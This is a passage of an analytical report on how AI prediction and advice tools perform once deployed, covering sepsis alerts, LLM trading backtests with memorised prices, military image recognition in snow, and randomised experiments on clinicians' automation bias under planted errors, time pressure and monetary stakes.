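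In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training at three other hospitals near Boston. Using one score per hospital stay, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each true one. They also checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. By that measure, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each true one.

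Hospitals can reduce alerts by silencing them for several hours after each one, as Wong and colleagues recommend for the new version. But in Tuttle and colleagues' test, silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the hourly AUC to 0.53, because early false alarms blocked correct later alerts. This may exaggerate the harm, since a silenced hour can count as a miss even if the first alert already has staff watching the patient. A hospital could check this in its own records before silencing alerts.

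As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Trading on remembered prices

In finance, the usual test is a backtest, which runs a trading strategy on past market data to see what it would have earned. But a language model's training data also includes information about the past. Suppose a model has read articles from 2023 about why a company's shares soared that spring. If a backtest then asks it what to buy in February 2023, it can favour those shares without any skill at forecasting, even if it hasn't memorised their prices. Hiding later news from the model doesn't remove what it learned in training. Telling it not to use its memory doesn't remove that knowledge either, according to earlier research on forecasting cited in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026).

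Wang (2026) tested this memory directly in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it market data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

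*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their results in half a year of 2021 and half a year of 2024, chosen because the market rose by almost the same amount in both (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 also averaged at least 85% on each type of question about past prices and market events.

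Memory is therefore a likely cause of the drop, but comparing two half-years can't rule out other causes. Different shares can rise in two periods with the same overall market return, and the designers may have tuned the agents to older markets.

A backtest can also leak future information even when the model has not memorized any. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When he used the actual publication times and traded at the next opening, it lost 0.07% per trade. Many headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded at prices set before the news was published.

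### More years and more shares

Short backtests on a few famous companies are also a problem because researchers tend to pick companies that are famous for having done well. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-tested FinMem, an agent whose designers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months in which the shares fell by 20%. When re-tested over the same months, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o.

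They then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024, including companies that had since left the stock market. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year on average, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. FinAgent earned more than buying and holding on shares that had recently risen (14.0% against 9.9%), but less relative to the risk it took. Wang points out that the models' training data covers these years, which should have helped the agents and so makes their poor results more convincing.

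Wang's own backtest used six small or mid-sized models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. They traded shares in 56 large US companies in three periods. The table shows the results when names and dates were hidden from the models.

| Period | US market (S&P 500 fund) | Models' average returns, lowest to highest | Simple trend-following rule |
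|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026, rising | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022, falling | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and recovery | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |

The models lost less in 2022 mainly because they kept over half their money in cash, so the smaller losses are not strong evidence of good judgement. In the 2020 crash, they sold too late and bought back too slowly. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% when it hit bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. All the 2020 returns are inflated because the 56 companies were picked from those that are large today. Holding all of them equally would have earned 40.1%.

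To measure skill at picking shares, Wang subtracted from each run's return what anyone could have earned by holding the market and favouring the same types of shares. Investors call the remainder alpha. None of his 91 runs had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero, but this is weak evidence that the models lacked skill, because a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to pass the test. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models had little or no skill on average. *From Knowing to Doing* reports much the same result after controlling for memory, with one model near zero and the rest negative.

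The six models did not include larger ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which might do better. The agents also traded alone, with nobody to reject a bad trade.

### What ten weeks of live trading can prove

Testing models on live prices prevents them from recalling the outcome, because it has not happened yet. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models simulated portfolios for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. Every model made money in the portfolios of 15 US shares and cash, with returns from 1.8% for Qwen3-235B Thinking to 6.3% for GPT-4.1. Because all the models profited, a rising market is a more likely explanation than trading skill.

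The same models also bet on Polymarket, where people trade contracts on events such as a recession or a ceasefire. Seventeen of the 21 models lost money there. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 20.5%, Qwen3-235B Thinking lost 57.6%, and GPT-4.1, which had done best on shares, lost 33.7%. All the models chose among the same ten questions, some of which were closely related, so a few surprising events could have caused many of the losses.

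A simple calculation shows how little ten weeks can prove. Suppose a trader's skill adds a percentage points a year to the market's return, and luck moves the result away from the market's by a typical s points a year. After T years, skill has added about a × T points, but the typical effect of luck is s × √T. The ratio of skill to luck is therefore:

(a / s) × √T

This ratio needs to be about 2 for the evidence to be convincing. A trader with a = 5, which would be an excellent record, and s = 10 needs 16 years to reach it. After 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, skill has added 1 point and luck typically moves the result by 4.5 points, so this trader would be behind the market about 41% of the time.

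Testing many models at once makes it likely that at least one will do well by luck. If 21 traders without skill made independent bets, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would pass a standard 5% significance test.

Luck also weakens one of Yu and colleagues' main conclusions, that general ability doesn't translate into trading success. They based this on finding almost no correlation (0.05) between models' returns on shares and their scores on a public leaderboard of general ability. But returns over 50 days are so noisy that they could easily have hidden a real relationship.

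Longer live tests would help, but *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) notes that nobody can repeat a live test to check it, and that models can trade very differently from run to run. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live test designed to run indefinitely, which had run for two months at the time of the report, while an earlier one lasted 24 days. By the time a live test has run for years, the models that started it will be obsolete. A firm could then show that its whole trading process works, but not that its latest model does.

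### Tanks in snow

Bad weather can make military image recognition less accurate. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) relays figures from 2024 for Maven, the US targeting system. Its algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow.

These figures could be the software's sensitivity or the predictive value of its labels. If they are sensitivity, the software misses 70 of every 100 tanks in snow, which can endanger soldiers who meet them. If they are predictive value, 70 of every 100 objects labelled as tanks in snow are something else, perhaps lorries or tractors, and an officer who relied on the labels could attack civilians. The Brennan Center's wording fits sensitivity better but is ambiguous, and the Center doesn't give the number of images or the kinds of tank.

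If a tenth of the test images had snow, the average score over all weather would be 57%, which would hide most of the drop.

Snow makes tanks harder for people to see too, so the fair comparison is with human analysts looking at the same images. A commander also can't use the 2024 figures to judge how well today's software works. By March 2026, Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which the military was using to speed up target analysis, and a test of image recognition doesn't cover that work.

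### Who can check

| | Medicine | Finance | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Hospital and definition of sepsis | Dates after the model's training | Weather |
| Reported drop | AUC from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 | Total returns 50% to 72% lower | Correct identifications from 60% to 30% |
| Who can run the test | A hospital with the software and its own records | Anyone with price data and a publicly available agent | Mainly the military and its contractors |
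| What outsiders can't see | Full details of a proprietary model | Models' training data and firms' private trading systems | Much of the software, the images and the test results |

It is probably a coincidence that the drops look similar in size, because the three measures aren't comparable and large drops attract more attention than small ones. Even the AUC lost at least half of its margin above chance. A model can also perform about as well elsewhere as its developer reported, as Epic's second version did.

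The sectors differ more in how easily someone can discover a drop in performance. Michigan's researchers needed only the scores and their own patients' records, and a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis. Anyone can look up how a share's price moved next, although academic tests of public agents may reveal little about the private systems that banks use. In war, nobody may ever confirm what a destroyed vehicle was, and the Brennan Center notes that even the military finds proprietary software hard to inspect. It also reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

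## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Re-testing a model on old records shows how often its predictions were right, but not what a nurse or a patient would have done with them. To study that, researchers give people cases with known answers and randomly assign the kind of advice each person gets. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference between their answers is probably due to the advice. Researchers can also measure how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Both rates are part of the joint-accuracy formula, and testing the software alone can't measure either. The simplest experiments add no special pressure, so they provide a baseline for those that do.

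### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

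The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
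|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to about 47% of cases.

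Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users gave only part of the relevant information in their first message, and just 7 of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

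Users then left many good suggestions out of their final answers. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, so users picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance.

On their institute's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with a web search or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but the groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what action to take, which matters more to a patient's health. The models were also worse at choosing actions than at naming conditions. Even with the full scenario, they chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who followed them perfectly would still have been wrong in nearly half of cases.

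Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while its users got less than 20% right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. Scripting a patient's replies, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, could therefore show whether a model asks good questions, but not what a real user would tell it or do with its answer.

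Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, which would matter a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's account alone. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with newer models and human users. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists a similar trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, as completed. Members of the public used either DeepSeek or a search engine, but the results don't appear to be public yet.

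### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

The Ohio State University intensive-care experiment, in which an AI tool misled nurses on cases they could judge well alone, also shows how much the effect of AI advice depends on its quality. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would soon need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. The algorithm was right about some patients and badly wrong about others.

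The researchers report in AI Frontiers that participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergencies 3 points higher on average than other patients. A 60% improvement would widen that difference to 4.8 points. A 120% decline would reverse it to −0.6, meaning that the nurses worried slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

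An average can hide such a reversal. If a tool improves performance by 60% on nine cases out of ten and worsens it by 108% on the tenth, the average is still a 43% improvement. The researchers therefore argue for Joint Activity Testing, which tests people and algorithms together on cases where the algorithm does well, moderately and badly, and reports the results for each kind of case separately. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would not have revealed the reversal.

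The experiment gives strong reason to test nurses and AI tools together, but it can't show how often a real tool would mislead nurses. To estimate that, a hospital also needs to know how often the tool makes bad predictions for its own patients. Such tests are slow and expensive, and most of the group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

### Physicians who could change their answers

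Doctors who receive good advice don't necessarily benefit from it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early randomised trial, found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did better on its own. One possible explanation is that doctors form an opinion and then refuse to change it.

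Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians would change their decisions after receiving AI advice. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing shortness of breath after a walk, in a case designed to test the triage of chest pain. They also saw a heart tracing, then answered four multiple-choice questions. After each one, they received advice from GPT-4 and could revise their answer. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

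Many of the gains came from the first question, where only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct action, giving aspirin and sending the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days. Revising their answers helped the physicians because GPT-4 correctly recommended the emergency department when the researchers prepared its advice in 2023. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead, which would have confirmed the physicians' most common mistake.

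The trial is also weaker evidence for AI advice than one that randomised who received it, because it randomised only which actor each physician saw. Every physician received the advice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question again. A comparison group that reconsidered without AI would have shown how much. GPT-4 also had an advantage because the written case summary it was given stated the abnormality in the heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. The researchers think this made little difference because the patient's risk category would have been the same without it.

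### When researchers plant the errors

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong advice by inserting mistakes on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

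Physicians who received the altered advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial's comparison group received correct advice, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, describes it as unassisted. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than correct advice, but does not show whether it is worse than no advice. Other research suggests that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below the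 baseline.

An earlier experiment on reading mammograms found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

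People who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in a randomly chosen subset.

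When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. So about 70% of the agreement would probably have happened without the doctor seeing the suggestion. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant.

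Overall, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though consultations with it took 10.7% longer. This accuracy gain probably overstates the benefit in a real clinic, because the doctors without AI couldn't look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

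### Tested remedies

A hospital could require doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so they have their own view to compare it with. The physicians in the chest-pain experiment did this and still changed many wrong answers to right ones, so committing first doesn't seem to make people ignore good advice. It's unclear from that experiment whether committing first protects them from bad advice, because everyone committed first and the advice was mostly good. The method also takes time, and it doesn't suit an alarm that sounds before a nurse has looked at the patient.

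Another remedy is to have the model explain its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers left the model's errors as they were.

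| GPT-4's output | Average length | First diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong first diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 209 words | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

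Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table gives little support for that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Some of the 12.2-point gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers compared only cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

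The list of five diagnoses seems to have made wrong advice more persuasive, although doctors routinely use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list, and in four or five with the other formats, so a few unusual cases could have influenced the comparison. Explanations triple the text a radiologist has to read. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting the relevant data made little difference once participants could see the algorithm's prediction, even when the data contradicted that prediction.

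The best evidence that doctors can be protected from wrong AI advice comes from a trial that showed them how uncertain the advice was. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

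The traffic light may also work less well on a model's natural mistakes than on errors that a researcher has inserted, which other models can easily contradict. Other models may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, in which case the light would be green and make the wrong advice more convincing.

Warnings can also increase underuse, and an experiment in which half the advice is wrong understates the harm this does. For example, if the ratings raised scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 4.8 points on cases with right advice, the average gain over equal numbers of each would be the observed 7.6 points. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, the same ratings would lower the average score by about 3.6 points. The actual effects could be much more favourable, and a missed error may do more harm than a rejected good suggestion. Before installing such a system,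 a hospital would need to measure both effects at a realistic error rate.

The evidence for training as a remedy is weaker. KAUST credits a course in AI literacy with a 27.5-point gain in diagnostic accuracy. But all 60 physicians in that trial (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*) had received training, so it couldn't separate the course's effect from the model's. The 20-hour course in the trial with planted ChatGPT-4o errors didn't fully protect physicians from them. It may still have reduced the harm, which researchers could test by giving the same wrong advice to untrained physicians.

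### Volunteers and written cases

Participants in the Oxford trial earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms they didn't have. A real patient has a stronger reason to keep asking questions and can describe details that a script leaves out, but may also be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not reproduce urgency and stress. These differences could make real patients better or worse at using a chatbot.

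Doctors who volunteer for AI experiments may be unusually open to AI. In the chest-pain experiment, 90% of the physicians expected language models to play a significant role in clinical decisions. Sceptical doctors might follow less of an AI's advice, good or bad. Experience could matter too. In the mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and 97% of the Ohio State participants were students. But the Ohio State researchers report that years of experience haven't reliably predicted who recovers from an AI's mistakes.

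Planted errors are much more frequent in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate in a working product. The advice was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammogram experiment and half the time in the trials with altered ChatGPT advice. People tend to trust advice more when errors are rarer, so automation bias could be stronger in everyday use. Newer models probably also have different error rates, but none of the experiments gave people advice from GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.

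A written case also ends as soon as the participant answers. In a hospital, a blood test may contradict a wrong diagnosis an hour later, or a colleague may question it on the next shift, so a 28-point drop in diagnostic scores doesn't mean that 28 more patients in every 100 would be harmed.

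## Experiments that add time pressure or higher stakes

The physicians who diagnosed six cases with altered ChatGPT-4o advice had 75 minutes. To learn how people use AI when they are rushed, researchers have to vary the time limit and include a group that works without AI under the same deadline. Hurried doctors with AI may well do worse than calm doctors with AI, but an understaffed hospital can only choose whether its hurried doctors have AI. A complete experiment therefore covers four conditions: calm and hurried, each with and without AI.

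### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested all four conditions on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Doctors need this estimate because genetic tests only work on samples with enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

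The participants first assessed the images alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again and could see an image-recognition model's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The model made natural mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten-second countdown | Increase |
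|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 | 0.5 |

Hurried experts with AI were more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it. The countdown lowered accuracy by 1.7 points without AI and 0.5 points with it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI improved accuracy overall is stronger, although the round with AI always came second, so practice may have contributed.

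To measure how much the experts relied on the AI, Rosbach and colleagues compared each final estimate with the expert's own first estimate and with the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Reliance measures how far experts moved from their first estimate toward the AI's, from 0 if they ignored the AI to 1 if they adopted its estimate. For example, an expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 35% has a reliance of 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Higher reliance isn't necessarily bad, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a sensible way to reduce error.

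Relying more on the AI does harm when its estimate is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues looked for cases in which the AI had apparently led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one method of DNA sequencing requires. They counted a case if the expert's first estimate was on the right side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. Time pressure therefore didn't make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it.

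Hurried experts could have made more severe errors because they moved closer to wrong estimates. But the 8.4-point difference could also be due to chance. Its standard error is about 6 points, because errors varied widely between cases and each group had only 19 cases. Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without AI. An expert who estimates 24% today may estimate 27% two weeks later, and a second round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

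The AI also looks worse when judged by the 25% threshold than by average error. Correct AI estimates moved experts to the right side of the threshold in 29 cases, while wrong estimates moved them to the wrong side in 38. The difference could be due to chance, but a hospital that uses this threshold should check decisions at the threshold separately, since a lower average error doesn't guarantee better decisions about which samples to test.

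### What a deadline means for a model

In *The PERFORM Study*, Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025) gave 60 multiple-choice cases, 20 of them with a time limit, to 24 resident doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology at the University of Messina and to eight language models. The models, tested in May and November 2024, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their average accuracy was 76.9% without a time limit and 67.5% with one. The residents' accuracy fell much further, from 73.2% to 49.6%.

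A deadline gives a person less time to read and think. It affects a model only if the software cuts its reasoning short or the instructions include the deadline, as in the simulations where a medical model was told it was busy. Most of these models answer a multiple-choice question within seconds, so a time limit designed for people probably would not have restricted them.

The models may have scored lower because the 20 timed questions were harder, and their drop wasn't statistically significant. To adjust for difficulty, Martinelli and colleagues multiplied the residents' timed score by 1.139, which raised it to 56.5%. This factor equals the ratio of the models' two scores (76.9 / 67.5), so the adjustment assumes that harder questions caused the models' entire drop. If so, time pressure lowered the residents' score by about 17 points instead of 24.

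The adjustment works only if the timed questions were harder by the same amount for doctors as for models. The researchers could have avoided the problem by swapping the timed and untimed questions for half of the residents. Rosbach and colleagues did something similar with their two sets of images.

The models' lead over the residents grew from 3.7 points without a time limit to 17.9 points with one. Every resident worked alone, so this doesn't show that AI would help hurried doctors, though it is a good reason to test whether it does. Martinelli and colleagues project from the separate scores of residents and models that AI would improve first-year residents' performance by 29.7% and make no significant difference to fifth-year residents. In practice, a hurried resident might not have time to read the model's answer, or might follow it when it was wrong.

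### AI at the start or at the end

Whether AI saves time can depend on when people get access to it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 US adults to imagine serving on a city council and decide whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the city's water. Accepting meant dropping the city's lawsuits. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay explaining their decision.

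The researchers randomly assigned participants to have a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the whole time, the last third or not at all. Their essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
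|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late when they had ten minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also scored higher than those who never had it (3.80 against 2.75). That comparison is the most relevant one for a hurried decision-maker, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. None of the differences in essay score at 30 minutes was significant either.

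Participants who got late access in the ten-minute version had the lowest average of any group, and 38% of them reported being unable to use the chatbot effectively. A tool that gives advice shortly before a decision is due may take more time than it saves.

People who started with the chatbot gained little from 20 extra minutes because they added few ideas of their own. With 30 minutes instead of ten, those who had it throughout made only 0.07 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, while people without it made 2.10 more. With 30 minutes, chatbot users also recalled the main points of only about two documents on average, compared with three for people without AI. A doctor who remembers less of a patient's record could find it harder to revise a plan when a new test result arrives.

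When people had 30 minutes, the one clear benefit of late access was that they wrote less one-sided essays than people without AI, apparently because some asked the chatbot for opposing arguments. Having people form their own view first, which is one remedy for automation bias, may therefore work better when they have enough time.

Like the pathology experiment, these results suggest that AI is most useful when time is short. But the essay score rises with the number of arguments, and a council member can list many arguments and still make a poor decision. Zhi and colleagues also found no case in their own testing where the chatbot misstated a document, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hurried people handle wrong advice.

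### Money at stake

Researchers can't ethically make a patient's life depend on an experiment, so they usually raise the stakes with money. Two papers with the same main title reached opposite conclusions about the effect of raising them this way.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid online workers to identify fake hotel reviews. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. One group of 40 received a fixed payment. Another group of 45 could lose $0.80 of a $2 bonus for each mistake on some reviews, and $0.10 of a $1 bonus for each mistake on others.

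When a mistake cost $0.80, people switched to the AI's correct answers more often than the fixed-pay group did, and rejected its wrong answers about as often. When a mistake cost $0.10, people rejected wrong answers less often than the fixed-pay group. Haduong and Smith concluded that pressure improves the use of AI advice. But accuracy was 49% with performance pay and 48% with fixed pay, about the same as guessing. The AI couldn't have helped much, because the researchers had deliberately chosen reviews on which it was wrong half the time.

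The benefit was less clear in a second experiment, in which Haduong and Smith showed 76 workers the same kind of advice and also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's prediction. People who could lose $0.80 were no longer significantly more likely than the fixed-pay group to switch to a right answer. Those who could lose $0.10 again rejected wrong advice less often. Haduong and Smith suspect the highlighting made the AI too persuasive.

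Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in virtual creatures made of blocks. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 images. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they would start to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group was told that it was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus below 90%. The high-stakes group took longer to decide with AI, but they were no more accurate and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

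In Johnson's experiment, taking longer helped people resist wrong AI advice when stakes were low, but not when they were high. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer than average roughly tripled the odds that someone would stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, the corresponding ratio was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1. Johnson writes that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but a ratio of about 1 means that extra time made little difference.

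The participants may not have felt any difference in stakes. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnosis at a median of 5 out of 5. A few pounds is also a poor substitute for the prospect of harming a patient or facing a lawsuit, so neither paper can show how a doctor's fear of a fatal mistake affects their use of AI.

### Air Force planners against the clock

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Software teams from companies and the Air Force built planning tools and tested them with military staff.

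The second experiment, in July, tested tools for choosing a weapon for each target. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams without them, and were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave more modest numbers and said that not all of the software's options were workable. As an example of what it could overlook, he described an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

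In the third experiment, in September, staff and software had to produce complete plans, such as how to reroute aircraft after an attack on their home base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports how long staff and the best software took and what share of each group's plans were workable.

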